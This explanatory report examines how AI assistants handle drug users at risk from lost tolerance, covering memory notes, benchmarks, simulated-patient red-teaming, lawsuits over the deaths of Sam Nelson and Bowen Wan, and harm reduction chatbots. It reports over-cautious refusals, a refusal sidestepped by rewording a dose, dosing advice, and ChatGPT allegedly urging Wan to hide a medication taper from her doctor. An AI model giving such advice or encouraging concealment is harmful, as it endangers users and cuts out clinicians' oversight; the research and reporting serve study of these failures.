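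Stored memories about a person also go out of date. In the forum that Yu and colleagues studied, 45% of pairs of consecutive posts by the same person fell into different stages, although half of all pairs were no more than ten days apart. Some of those changes must be classification errors, but a note that someone is "in recovery" or "using heroin" could easily be wrong by the next conversation. An undated note that someone "recently left prison" is worse, because it will look just as recent a year later. Even with a date, the note isn't enough to judge the person's tolerance, which also depends on what they have used since release.

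False alarms also build up. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of conversations about opioids, and its errors are independent, 64% of people who never go through a transition will have at least one false flag after 20 such conversations. An assistant that stored every flag as a fact would treat most of these users as people who had just left prison or treatment. It would do better to keep the person's own statement, with the date, and discard its guesses.

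Families share devices and accounts, so a remark about heroin that the assistant remembers could come up while a partner or parent is using it. Someone who mentioned a prison sentence to get help with a job application may not expect it to come up when they ask about back pain. Carpenter and colleagues support using language models to follow drug trends across a population, but strongly oppose using them to profile individuals who might be taking opioids. A memory is less like a profile if the person knows it exists and can read, correct and delete it.

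## Tests of chatbots on drug questions and simulated patients

Researchers have tested chatbots on drug facts, on long conversations with simulated patients, and on whether they ask for information that a user has left out. None of the tests described here reports a score for whether a chatbot notices or asks about lost tolerance, release from prison or interrupted treatment. Several include people who may be at one of these moments, but the graders assessed other things.

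### Accuracy on drug facts

*HRIPBench* (Wang, Diao and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 language models on 2,160 questions about drugs. The correct answers came from four harm reduction sources, including the British government's Talk to Frank service. Of the questions, 1,638 call for a yes or no answer, such as whether it is safe to drive after taking a certain drug. Another 372 call for a quantity, such as how quickly a drug takes effect, and 150 concern the risk of combining two drugs.

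The models answered between 59% and 89% of the yes-or-no questions correctly. Judging from the published figures, "no" was the right answer about 52% of the time, so the worst model did little better than one that always answered "no". GPT-4.1 was right 88% of the time. In about seven in eight of its errors, it answered "no" when the right answer was "yes", which for most of these questions means it was too cautious. When the researchers supplied relevant passages from the sources, nearly all the models improved, and the best reached 95%.

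The models did much worse on quantities. Their accuracy was often below 60%, even when the researchers accepted answers off by up to 50%. The models tended to overstate the risk of drug combinations, but with serious exceptions. One model, o4-mini, described mixing opioids with ketamine as low risk under careful medical supervision, although the source rated the combination as dangerous.

The benchmark has categories for safety, contraindications, requirements, dosage, timing, purity and drug combinations, but none for lost tolerance, recent release or a gap in treatment. Half of the questions have ten words or fewer, which leaves little room for the asker's circumstances. Each reply had to begin with a yes or no, a number or a risk category, so a model that asked when the person had last used would have counted as failing to respond. A number that matched the source would earn full marks,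 even though it could be dangerous for someone who had finished detoxification that week.

The lead researcher later built a prototype that gives harm reduction information. In the doctoral thesis *AI applications in supporting online vulnerable communities* (Wang, 2026), expert moderators of online drug communities judged the prototype more effective than the automated tools already on Reddit. Their opinion of the replies is encouraging, but it doesn't show what happened to anyone who read them.

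In a smaller test, *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models*, Choo, Smith and colleagues (2026) gave four chatbots 12 prompts about filters for injecting drugs and about local services in Victoria, Australia. Gemini 2.5 Flash earned 87% of the available points, ChatGPT-4o 77%, a version of DeepSeek R1 22% and Llama 4 18%. The DeepSeek and Llama models refused to explain how to use a filter.

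One of the 12 prompts is about whether a filter makes it safe to inject MS Contin, a slow-release morphine tablet. A filter removes particles and some bacteria, but it doesn't stop morphine from slowing a person's breathing, which is the greater danger for someone who has lost tolerance. The scoring rubric's headings cover filters, heating, infections, vein care and services, but not tolerance, so the test can miss this danger. Choo and colleagues also asked no follow-up questions, so their scores don't show how the chatbots would behave in a conversation.

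### Accurate answers that are too general

*Artificial intelligence tools answer addiction questions accurately but lack medical nuance* (Petrova, 2026) describes how researchers at Florida Atlantic University chose 14 common questions about addiction and put them to the fifth version of ChatGPT. Pairs of raters scored three answers as excellent, nine as needing a little more explanation, two as needing moderately more, and none as unsatisfactory.

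The answer about managing withdrawal did not mention that withdrawal from alcohol or benzodiazepines can be fatal. For someone about to stop drinking at home, that warning would matter more than the rest of the answer. The answer still counted as satisfactory because raters reserved the lowest score for answers that were incorrect or dangerously misleading.

One of the three excellent answers addressed whether a relapse means failure. It explained that returning to use is a normal part of recovery and may call for a change in treatment. That is accurate and kind, but a person who asks this question may have just used again or be thinking about it, and their tolerance may be low. Petrova credits the answer's accuracy and empathetic tone but mentions no criterion for warning about overdose. The questions came partly from ChatGPT itself, so they were probably clearer than questions written by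 people in distress.

Questions from real people are more likely to contain signs of a transition. *A Scoping Review of Large Language Model Chatbot Use* (Harding, Bovopoulos and colleagues, 2025) found only five studies of chatbots as a source of information on alcohol and other drugs. In one of them, Giorgi and colleagues put 75 questions from Reddit to GPT-4 and LLaMA-2, and seven clinicians rated the replies. Both models gave some dangerous answers.

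One of the Reddit users asked whether they could still enjoy drugs occasionally without relapsing. This person has probably stopped using, and if the drug was an opioid, using even once could be fatal. A safe reply would depend on what they used to take and how long ago they stopped. Giorgi and colleagues rated the quality of the answers, but the review reports no separate score for asking about either fact. Another review, *Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, warns that models present their answers confidently whether or not they are correct. A reader may therefore see no sign that an answer rests on a wrong assumption about them.

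*Readability, linguistic complexity, and stigma in ChatGPT responses to opioid use disorder* (2025) compared GPT-4o's answers to 50 common questions with answers published by American health organisations. The chatbot's answers averaged 254 words, against 77 for the organisations, and were three to four school grades harder to read by most readability formulas. Even a correct warning about tolerance would be easy to miss in a reply of that length.

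The same study describes ChatGPT and the health organisations as similar in how often they used stigmatising terms, but this finding is weak. ChatGPT averaged 0.98 such terms per answer and the health organisations 0.28, with a confidence interval for the difference from 1.3 fewer to 3.3 more for ChatGPT. The study therefore cannot rule out that ChatGPT used these terms considerably more often.

### Simulated patients

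A simulated patient can reveal information gradually, as real people do. *Assessing Generative AI Chatbots for Alcohol Misuse Support* (Uscher-Pines, Sousa and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the RAND Corporation, tested seven publicly available chatbots, some general-purpose and others specialised in behavioural health. The researchers invented a person with an alcohol problem, wrote 25 prompts using real Reddit posts, and put them to the chatbots over seven simulated days. Four clinicians then rated each transcript.

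The seven chatbots scored highest on average for empathy (4.6 out of 5) and lowest for quality of information (2.7). Overall averages for individual chatbots ranged from 2.1 to 4.5, with no significant difference between general-purpose and specialised products. All seven avoided judgemental language, but each gave at least one piece of advice that was inappropriate, overstated or inaccurate, so a warm reply is not good evidence that the advice is sound.

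Stopping abruptly after heavy drinking is one of the most dangerous moments with alcohol. The clinicians scored the chatbot on empathy, information, usefulness, responsiveness and awareness of its limits. They did not separately score whether it asked about recent drinking, though asking could have affected several of these scores. Because the case involved alcohol misuse, it did not test whether a chatbot would recognise lost tolerance to opioids.

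In *Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support*, Steenstra, Pedrelli and colleagues (2026) automated both sides of the conversation. This is a form of red teaming, or deliberately probing a system for harmful failures. They created 15 simulated patients with alcohol use disorder by combining five clinical profiles with three levels of readiness to change. A language model played each patient and updated ten ratings, such as hopelessness and craving, after every reply. Between sessions, it wrote an account of the patient's week, including any relapse or other harm.

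Across 369 sessions with six AI agents, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI, the researchers found that some agents reinforced simulated patients' delusions and failed to de-escalate suicide risk. Nine people with clinical training or experience rated a sample of the simulated patients for realism, giving an average of 3.8 out of 5. The harms in the simulated weeks are still only model predictions of what might follow, so their frequency can't be taken as the rate of harm among real users.

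This test gives credit for asking questions, but only in a crisis. If a patient seems suicidal, for instance, the agent should ask directly whether they are thinking of killing themselves. The other crises are threats to other people and severe psychological breakdown. Neither the crises nor the list of later harms includes accidental overdose or dangerous withdrawal.

Steenstra and colleagues' method is easy to adapt because its list of later harms already includes relapse and dropping out of treatment. If a simulated patient drops out between sessions, researchers could check whether the agent asks about it in the next one. The study did not include such a measure. Researchers would also need to simulate patients who use opioids, for whom a few missed weeks of methadone could change which answer is safe.

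### Suzy, a chatbot for people in treatment

The chatbot Suzy supports people between appointments with their clinic or recovery coach by offering help with cravings, appointment reminders and details of local services. In Comulada, Swendeman and colleagues (2026), *Development, Feasibility, Acceptability, and Usability of an Artificial Intelligence–Powered Chatbot (Suzy)*, eight patients tried a scripted version and gave it an average usability score of 93 out of 100. The team then rebuilt Suzy with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but no patients used the new version in the study, so the score applies only to the scripted one.

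Seven members of the team tested the new version by pretending to be patients. They noticed that Suzy tended to assume too early what the user wanted, and agreed that it should usually ask for more information first. Four experts then each reviewed 50 artificial messages and decided which ones Suzy should answer with a safety notice. The developers used these judgements to train a model that sorts incoming messages. Urgent messages receive safety information, ordinary ones go to the main chatbot, and ambiguous ones go to "dig deeper", a route where Suzy asks a clarifying question.

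The last route would suit a message such as "just got out". But the team describes the sorting mainly in terms of self-harm and harm to others, gives no accuracy figures for it, and doesn't report a test message about lost tolerance or missed medication. Comulada and colleagues are now piloting Suzy with people who take medication for opioid use disorder, among whom interrupted treatment should be common.

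### The same question from a patient, a parent or a nurse

*Who's Asking?* (Kaur, Ayad and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing how an assistant responds to a person's circumstances. The researchers collected 5,107 questions from a Reddit forum for people recovering from opioid addiction, then had a language model write three versions of each, as if from a patient, a caregiver and a practitioner. The versions conveyed the role through details and tone, usually without naming it. The researchers put all 15,321 versions to five models.

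Replies to users in the role of patient or caregiver contained 17% more support and 19% less knowledge content than replies to practitioners. Patients and caregivers may need a specific warning more than practitioners do, although simpler replies may suit a frightened parent, and less knowledge content does not necessarily make a reply less safe.

Many of these questions probably involve transitions, since they come from a recovery forum. One example in the paper is from someone three days into detoxification. Another is from someone who has been off fentanyl for a year after injecting for 13 years. They have strong urges, believe they can handle it and ask how long cravings last. A model could answer that question well without mentioning that the dose they used to take could now kill them.

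Kaur and colleagues measured knowledge, support and readability, so they would not have scored that omission separately. Researchers could check the replies for it, but the comparison would still be loose. Changing the role also changed much of the wording and often several facts about the asker, so it would be hard to tell which detail changed a reply.

### Do assistants ask for missing information?

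In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) tested four older chatbots on 222 general medical questions in late 2024. Physicians judged 22% to 43% of replies problematic and 5% to 13.5% unsafe, depending on the chatbot. The most common problem was failing to ask about the patient's history. For example, all four chatbots gave inadequate answers about bleeding in pregnancy, where the possible causes depend on how far along the pregnancy is.

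The questions covered internal medicine, women's health and children's health, and the paper reports no separate result for drug use. Only one physician rated the replies to each question, so another might have classified some differently.

Newer benchmarks give models credit for asking questions. *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical tests, includes HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025. HealthBench has 48,562 scoring criteria, and one of its themes is noticing when key information is missing and asking for it. Draelos and colleagues point out that HealthBench penalises unsafe advice only if a clinician listed that advice in the criteria for that conversation. Similarly, a model would lose no points for overlooking a recent release from prison unless someone had written a criterion about it.

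*K-Bench* (Vowels, Vowels and colleagues, 2026) provides the most recent scores for asking about risk. The researchers tested 33 models in 125 configurations, each with the same 200 simulated patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. The cases involve suicide, self-harm, domestic violence, substance misuse or no risk. An automated judge scored the replies, and in a validation exercise it matched clinicians' agreed ratings on 94% of items.

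Scores averaged 99.8 out of 100 for clinical judgement and 79.9 for exploring risk, where they ranged from 22.1 to 93.1. Nearly all the models could therefore respond sensibly to a danger they knew about, but some were much worse at asking the questions that would reveal it. The leading models did well on both, and GPT-5.5 had the highest overall score for substance misuse, at 97.6.

These scores are a good reason not to assume that current assistants rarely ask questions, but they don't show whether the assistants would ask about tolerance. Vowels and colleagues keep the test cases private so that developers can't train models on them, and the published categories have no separate score for lost tolerance, release or interrupted treatment. The cases are all conversations about mental health, and 160 of the 200 contain an active risk. In ordinary use, the only clue to a risk might be one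 sentence in a question about painkillers.

*A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) suggests how a model could decide what to ask. Its system lists the situations that could fit a question, looks for the missing fact that would best distinguish between them, and asks about it before passing the question to another model to answer. For someone asking about their usual amount of heroin, that fact would be how long they had gone without opioids. The evidence so far comes from controlled tests on two health tasks, and the researchers say the method still needs testing with real users.

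Most of the tests used models that newer ones have since replaced:

| Test | Models included | Credit for asking questions |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Diao and colleagues | GPT-4.1, o4-mini, Llama 3.3 | None; a question counts as no answer |
| Choo and colleagues | ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 | None |
| Evaluation described by Petrova | ChatGPT, fifth version | None reported |
| Uscher-Pines and colleagues | Seven public chatbots | No separate score |
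| Steenstra and colleagues | ChatGPT, Gemini, Character.AI | In a psychological crisis |
| Kaur and colleagues | GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 | None |
| Draelos and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash | Yes, for medical history |
| Vowels and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 | Yes, for exploring risk |

Even GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 now have more capable successors, so the low scores for drug quantities in 2025 probably understate how accurate today's assistants are on drug facts. But a model can state correctly that tolerance falls after a month without opioids and still fail to apply this when a user mentions jail, and a test of drug facts would not detect that failure.

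### Paired conversations that differ in one detail

A direct test would use pairs of conversations that are identical except for one fact. For example, a man might write that he used to inject heroin every day, is seeing his old dealer tonight and wants to know whether the local supply contains fentanyl. In one version he adds that he has just spent three weeks in jail, and in the other that he spent those weeks at home, using as usual. Any consistent difference between the replies must come from that detail.

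The reply to the man leaving jail should warn him that his old dose may now be too much, or ask whether he used opioids or took methadone in jail. The reply to the man who stayed at home should not assume he has lost tolerance. Both replies should include advice about naloxone, so graders should not count that advice as evidence that the reply took the jail stay into account.

Invented results for two models and 200 pairs show why both versions are necessary:

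| Where the model warns or asks about lost tolerance | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both conversations | 165 | 8 |
| Jail conversation only | 15 | 132 |
| Home conversation only | 5 | 2 |
| Neither | 15 | 58 |

Model A gives the warning in 180 of the 200 jail conversations (90%) and Model B in 140 (70%), so a test that used only these conversations would rank Model A first. But Model A gives the same warning in 170 of the home conversations (85%), while Model B gives it in 10 (5%). The jail stay raises the warning rate by 5 percentage points in Model A and by 65 in Model B.

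Model B distinguishes the two situations much better, but it fails to warn 60 people who need the warning, three times as many as Model A. Which model is safer depends on how much harm an unnecessary warning does, which depends largely on its wording. Graders should therefore record the warning's wording as well as whether it appears.

Some pairs should test whether the model responds to the situation and not just to the word "jail". In these, a man might have received methadone throughout his sentence, or have gone to the jail only to visit his brother. Other pairs should replace the jail stay with detoxification or two weeks of missed methadone. The detail should sometimes appear early in a long conversation, or in a request for help with something else, such as writing an email to an employer.

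The clues should also vary in clarity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) uses direct disclosure, indirect disclosure, role-play and conversations over several turns in a sample benchmark on adolescent mental health. In the jail example, an indirect version might say only that the man is finally home. The best reply would be a short question, and a model that assumed he had been in jail should lose marks even if it was right.

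Clinicians and people who have used opioids could write the marking criteria together. More than one person should grade each reply, because even trained raters disagree about whether a reply asks enough. In the validation of K-Bench, pairs of clinicians gave the same rating on 82% of the items about exploring substance misuse. Graders could first read the reply without the user's message and record whether it mentions or asks about tolerance, then read the whole conversation and judge whether the reply was appropriate.

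The number of pairs matters most for measuring false alarms. If a model gave no false alarms in 200 home conversations, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5%, by the usual statistical rule of dividing three by the number of trials. At that rate, the 98,000 conversations without a transition in the earlier example would produce up to 1,470 false alarms. Showing that the rate was below 0.1% would take about 3,000 different home conversations with no false alarms. Running the same 200 conversations 15 times would show how consistently the model handles those 200, but little about how it handles others.

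## Assistants in real use and the rules their makers set

Most tests of chatbots cover a short exchange, but a person may return to the same assistant for months. The most detailed public accounts of long-term use come from two lawsuits against OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. In each, the parents of someone who died say the chatbot's advice contributed to the death. No court appears to have ruled on either claim by early December 2026.

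### Sam Nelson's 18 months of drug questions

SFGATE's *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) is based on chat logs that Leila Turner-Scott gave the news site after her son, Sam Nelson, died. In November 2023 Nelson, then 18, asked ChatGPT how much kratom, a herbal substance with opioid-like effects, would give him a strong high. He added that he wanted to avoid an overdose. ChatGPT refused to discuss it and told him to see a health professional. Nelson replied that in that case he hoped he wouldn't overdose, and closed the tab.

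Later versions of ChatGPT answered him. In February 2025 he asked about combining cannabis with a high dose of Xanax, a benzodiazepine, and ChatGPT told him it was unsafe. When he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount", it suggested specific amounts. In other conversations it helped him plan stronger trips on cough syrup and chose music for them.

The warnings never stopped completely. On 17 May 2025 a friend wrote from Nelson's account that he had taken a huge number of Xanax tablets the night before. ChatGPT replied that this was a life-threatening emergency and urged him to get help. But over the next ten hours of the conversation, it also advised him on lowering his tolerance so that a single tablet would affect him more. When he mentioned blurred vision and asked not to hear about the dangers, ChatGPT told him the blurring was probably temporary.

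Two weeks later, shortly after midnight on 31 May, Nelson told ChatGPT he had taken kratom and asked whether Xanax would ease the nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous, said he should take Xanax only if he had not had other depressants such as alcohol, and then suggested an amount. Nelson, who was 19, had been drinking. His mother found him dead that afternoon. The toxicology report attributed his death to alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which together had probably stopped his breathing.

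ChatGPT's condition about alcohol was sensible, but it left the check to someone already drunk. A direct question about what else he had taken might have revealed that he had been drinking, though he might not have answered truthfully. A toxicologist told SFGATE that he would never recommend any amount of Xanax to someone using kratom, and that AI fails to ask the follow-up questions that safe medical advice requires.

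Nelson's parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 12 May 2026. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) reports that they allege defective design, failure to warn, negligence and wrongful death, and say that ChatGPT practised medicine without a licence. One of their lawyers says in Tech Justice Law Project's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death* that ChatGPT recommended the drugs without even a basic warning that the mix could be fatal, but the logs don't support that. According to PPC Land's *Parents sue OpenAI after ChatGPT drug advice killed their son* (2026), their complaint quotes ChatGPT describing a similar mixture, earlier in the same conversation, as "how people stop breathing". The complaint's more damaging allegation is that ChatGPT suggested Xanax after writing this.

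OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available. It added that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care and that the company has continued to strengthen the chatbot's responses in sensitive situations.

### Why a stored note didn't help

Nelson died after mixing drugs at the end of a long escalation, and lost tolerance does not seem to have been the cause. According to the complaint, ChatGPT described his tolerance to kratom as high on the morning of his death. Four weeks earlier, it had allegedly offered him two "tolerance reset" plans for kratom, a gradual reduction and a short break, and suggested other drugs to ease the withdrawal, including phenibut, a depressant that can itself cause addiction. Nothing in these accounts indicates that Nelson completed either plan, but anyone who did and then went back to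 their old amount would face the danger that follows detoxification.

The day before he died, his mother had also taken him to a clinic, where he had a health screening and was given a number to call to book a psychiatrist. He had only just begun to look for help, so he was not yet in treatment.

The case is more informative about noticing change over time. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature recorded Nelson's drug problem in June 2024, almost a year before he died. Gizmodo's *Family Sues OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT’s Advice Led to Son’s Overdose Death* quotes the stored note as describing "a major substance abuse and polysubstance abuse problem". If the allegation is right, ChatGPT had already identified the problem. The family says ChatGPT used the note to tailor its drug advice when it should have referred him to professional help.

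The complaint also says that OpenAI limited how much of the earlier exchange the model reviewed before each reply. That review could leave out old refusals and warnings but still include notes about Nelson's preferences. A request that would have looked alarming beside his questions from 2023 might look like a small step from the previous day's. His messages rose from a few dozen a month in early 2023 to about 1,400 a month before his death. To notice and respond to the escalation, an assistant would need dated records of what he had asked and taken, and a rule for acting on changes in them.

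### Bowen Wan and the taper

In the second lawsuit, the assistant allegedly helped create a dangerous transition. Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer in Seattle, took lamotrigine to prevent epileptic seizures. Her parents sued OpenAI and Altman on 27 October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026). They allege that in January 2026 GPT-4o, the same model Nelson had used, gave her a plan to stop taking the drug in less than four weeks. Amazon was eliminating her job, and she wanted to be more fluent in interviews and thought lamotrigine was affecting her speech.

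Wan saw her doctor 13 days after the plan began. According to the complaint, ChatGPT had advised her not to mention the taper, and it praised her for declining a blood test of her lamotrigine level. She died about two weeks after the appointment. The medical examiner attributed her death to sudden unexpected death in epilepsy, and her lamotrigine level after death was about a fifth of the lower limit of the laboratory's stated range.

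The low level is consistent with her having followed the plan, but it doesn't prove that the taper killed her. Dupré (2026), in *Woman Dies After ChatGPT Coached Her to Decrease Dose of Medication*, reports that Wan's medication had become less effective around 2021 and that she had begun having seizures almost daily. People with frequent seizures already have a higher risk of sudden death. The speed of the taper doesn't settle the cause either, because the alleged plan took longer than the minimum period on the drug's American label. But the label is written for prescribers, who can watch for seizures and adjust the taper, and ChatGPT allegedly told Wan not to tell hers.

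Dupré, citing a *New York Times* review of the chats, describes an earlier exchange in which Wan asked whether she could take less of an antidepressant than her doctor had prescribed without telling the doctor. ChatGPT told her she could, and called this a common form of "self-initiated dosage adjustment", a term several medical professionals told the newspaper they had never heard. By 2025 she was exchanging more than 1,500 messages a week with ChatGPT, and told it she saw it as a friend.

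Lamotrigine isn't an opioid, and the danger of stopping it is seizures, as with alcohol or benzodiazepines. But someone could ask for a plan to come off methadone in the same way. Having written the plan, the assistant would know when the transition started and when it was due to end, so a better detector wouldn't help. The important questions are whether the assistant writes the plan at all and whether it encourages the person to tell their doctor.

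Papercuts' *Debugging my doctor*, a personal essay, gives a more favourable account. The writer used ChatGPT to work out a slower taper from a prescribed medicine, then explained the plan to the doctor, who agreed and kept prescribing to match it. The writer believes the standard advice might have caused lasting harm, but nobody can check this. The clearest difference from Wan's case is that the doctor knew about the plan.

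OpenAI responded to the Wan suit much as it did to the Nelson suit, saying that Wan had used an older version that is no longer available. That was true by October, but Wan died on or about 12 February 2026 and the company says it retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, so the model was in service throughout the alleged taper.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Tech Justice Law Project's *Case Update* reports that California has coordinated several lawsuits over GPT-4o so that one San Francisco court can handle their shared issues. The actions listed in San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) include five filed in 2025, before either the Nelson or the Wan suit. It is unclear whether those two have since joined. On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) described families who were still finding out whether the company could be held legally responsible.

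Both suits, filed in the same San Francisco court, allege that ChatGPT in effect practised medicine. In Wan's case, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*, the claim is that it designed a tapering schedule without a licence. The Nelson complaint also invokes a California law that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect in January 2026, seven months after Nelson died.

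### Drugbot and Toxibot

Some drug organisations have built their own chatbots. Cranstoun, a British treatment charity, runs Drugbot with the developer Substancy. The Argentine harm reduction association ARDA runs Toxibot, which people use through WhatsApp. Most of what is public about them comes from the people who built them, in Drink and Drugs News' *Screen time* and in interviews for TalkingDrugs' *Is There a Place for AI in Harm Reduction?*

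| | Drugbot | Toxibot |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Selected pages from organisations such as Crew 2000 and DrugScience, and from Wikipedia and PsychonautWiki, plus material by Cranstoun and Substancy | Resources from ARDA and other Spanish-language groups, plus drug-checking results |
| Role of the AI | One model sorts the question, then others answer from the selected pages | An adapted version of ChatGPT answers open questions |
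| Reported use | More than 20,000 messages in ten months | About 30,000 people in the first year |

The two usage figures are not comparable, because one person can send many messages. Drugbot's figure is also uncertain, because its makers say it has answered more than 20,000 messages from users, while TalkingDrugs gives the same number for messages used in testing.

Drugbot's makers have more control over what the AI may answer. When they found that its answers wrongly treated swallowing steroids as safer than injecting them, they set it to refuse all questions about steroids until they had added information and tested it again. A panel of harm reduction experts also rates anonymous transcripts. ARDA, by contrast, warns users that Toxibot's AI is experimental and that the association doesn't control its replies.

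Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano, in *Curated, Not Scraped*, argue that a drug chatbot should have approved sources, known exclusions and a set route for passing people to human help. They work for Substancy, so they have an interest in the conclusion, but the benchmark of drug facts described earlier supports the case for approved sources. Curation is less help with facts about the person asking, since a checked page on heroin can't show that the reader has just left detoxification. Tudor and Ezquerra-Romano warn that a user may not have the drug they think they have, but they do not discuss someone who takes the same drug as before with less tolerance.

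Neither Drink and Drugs News nor TalkingDrugs mentions lost tolerance in describing the services. The TalkingDrugs reporter asked Drugbot about tapering off heroin, a question someone approaching a transition might ask. Drugbot gave some initial advice and recommended organisations to contact, but the article does not say whether it warned about returning to an old dose. The Australian chatbot dib answers only from the Alcohol and Drug Foundation's website, so it could give that warning only if the relevant page covers tolerance and the chatbot retrieves it.

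These services may also see few people at high-risk transition moments. Drugbot's makers say that questions about MDMA, ketamine and powder cocaine are very frequent, although heroin also comes up regularly. Toxibot's use rises at weekends, particularly during large parties and festivals. If transitions are rare among these users, false alarms would be a problem here too.

Two of Drugbot's features could help someone who has been away. One lets users enter their location to find local support. When Drink and Drugs News published its article, people had triggered this feature 735 times since August. The makers say it brings people into services but don't report how many went. The other feature, still in development, would warn users when a Welsh drug-testing service finds that samples from their area contain something other than what the buyer expected. A person just out of prison could learn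 from these warnings that the local supply has changed.

### What OpenAI's rules required

OpenAI has rules for its users and a separate Model Spec that describes how its models should behave. According to PPC Land, the Nelson complaint quotes an updated version of the Spec that applied to GPT-4o after its launch in May 2024. On topics including drug use, the model was to "inform - not influence", and it was not to seem "judgmental" or "preachy".

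The family blames these instructions for the change from refusals to detailed advice, but as quoted, they don't call for recommending amounts. Telling someone that combining alcohol and Xanax can stop their breathing, or that their old dose may now be too much after prison, is informing them. The instructions would be a bigger obstacle to urging a person to give up drugs altogether. The family's lawyers chose these extracts from rules written for a model OpenAI has since retired, and the current wording may differ.

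OpenAI's usage policies set rules for the customer. As SFGATE described them in January 2026, they prohibited using ChatGPT for illicit activities, self-harm or tailored medical advice. OpenAI has cited such rules in its defence, saying in another case that a person who killed himself had misused the product. Such a rule does little to help someone who asks because they fear an overdose, particularly if rewording the question is enough to get an answer.

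The complaint says that Nelson took advice ChatGPT "was programmed to provide" and that such detailed advice contradicted OpenAI's safety metrics. These claims call for different remedies. If the model was following its instructions, OpenAI had to change them, but if it was breaking them, new instructions would help only if the model followed them throughout the conversation. OpenAI acknowledged in an August 2025 post, quoted by SFGATE, that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade".

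OpenAI's statements about guiding people to help are general. In January 2026 a spokesperson said that its models should give factual information, refuse or safely handle harmful requests, and encourage people to seek support in the real world. In May another spokesperson told Gizmodo that current safeguards are designed to identify distress and guide users to help. Safeguards that check only for distress and harmful requests could miss a man who left detoxification on Monday and cheerfully asks whether the local heroin contains fentanyl, because he isn't in distress and his request isn't obviously harmful.

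Nelson's parents want a court to order stricter rules, including fixed refusals for questions about illicit drugs and an automatic end to the conversation in a medical crisis. Fixed refusals would have blocked the advice on amounts, but they would also have produced more exchanges like the one in November 2023, when a teenager who said he was trying not to overdose got no safety information. Ending the conversation could cut someone off when they need to be told to call an ambulance.

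Both suits are against OpenAI and Altman, so they provide no evidence about the rules Anthropic and Google set for Claude and Gemini, or about how well those assistants follow them.

### How often assistants help or miss

EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* cites OpenAI data showing that about a quarter of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, or about 200 million people, ask about health each week. No published figure appears to show how many ask about drugs. If one in a thousand did, that would be 200,000 people a week, and two lawsuits could not show how most of their conversations go.

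The cases that become public are also unusual. Nelson's is known because his mother opened his computer to look for his friends' contact details and saw a conversation about Xanax. If an assistant warns someone about lost tolerance and they use less, or make sure a friend is there with naloxone, newspapers and courts have nothing to record. Failures can be just as hard to see. The registers that link prison releases to deaths contain no chat logs. If a man asked an assistant about his old dose on the evening of his release, got a poor answer and died, they would show only a drug-related death.

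Developers could get closer to an answer by reviewing real conversations. Drugbot's makers do this and call the transcripts very encouraging, with few mistakes. However, they publish no scores and cannot read all of the roughly 100 messages that arrive each day. A random sample would contain few transitions. If 2% of conversations involved one, as in the earlier worked example, 500 randomly chosen transcripts would include about ten. Reviewers would have to search for people who mention prison, detoxification or missed treatment, and check whether the reply took that into account.

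## What an assistant should say, and where it goes too far

Reviewers can't judge whether a reply took a transition into account unless they know what a good reply contains. Official guidance supplies most of the facts, and agencies in different countries largely agree on them. The guidance is less helpful on when a chatbot should raise them with someone who hasn't asked.

### Official advice at each transition

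SAMHSA, the American federal agency for addiction and mental health services, gives advice directly to people who use drugs in its *Overdose Prevention and Response Toolkit* (2023). The toolkit advises anyone who has recently gone without opioids, whether in jail, detoxification or hospital, never to use alone, to start with the lowest possible amount, to take it slowly and to test street drugs for fentanyl. It advises everyone who uses drugs to carry naloxone, learn the signs of an overdose and avoid mixing opioids with alcohol or sedatives. It also warns that street drugs have become more dangerous for people who took methadone or buprenorphine in jail and have since stopped.

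Some of this advice has become harder to follow in the United States. The toolkit suggests looking up a "never use alone" hotline, but in an April letter to grant recipients, SAMHSA (2026) ruled out federal health funding for lines that mainly keep people company while they use drugs. It also ruled out funding for test strips meant for people who use drugs, though it still allows funding for naloxone. The letter doesn't ban the lines or the strips, but some services may have closed, so an assistant should check that a line still operates before recommending it.

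For people leaving prison, the main advice is about naloxone and continued medication. WHO's *Community management of opioid overdose* recommends naloxone and training for anyone likely to witness an overdose, which includes a friend or parent who collects someone from prison. *My first 48 hours out* (Horsburgh, 2021) sets out guidelines for supplying naloxone on release. CSG Justice Center's *Implementing Evidence-Based Strategies to Reduce Overdose Risk during Reentry* stresses immediate access to any medication the person was taking inside. In the United States, access often depends on insurance, so helping someone apply for Medicaid may protect them as much as another warning.

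Before detoxification, staff should explain that tolerance will fall and that alcohol and benzodiazepines make using afterwards more dangerous. NICE, which writes clinical guidelines for England, makes this part of informed consent. Prescribe to Prevent's *Substance Use Disorder Treatment* quotes American federal guidance from 2015 that calls overdose prevention, including naloxone, "an essential complement" to detoxification. A patient may have heard all this while deciding whether to start detoxification, weeks before they needed it, so an assistant shouldn't assume they remember it.

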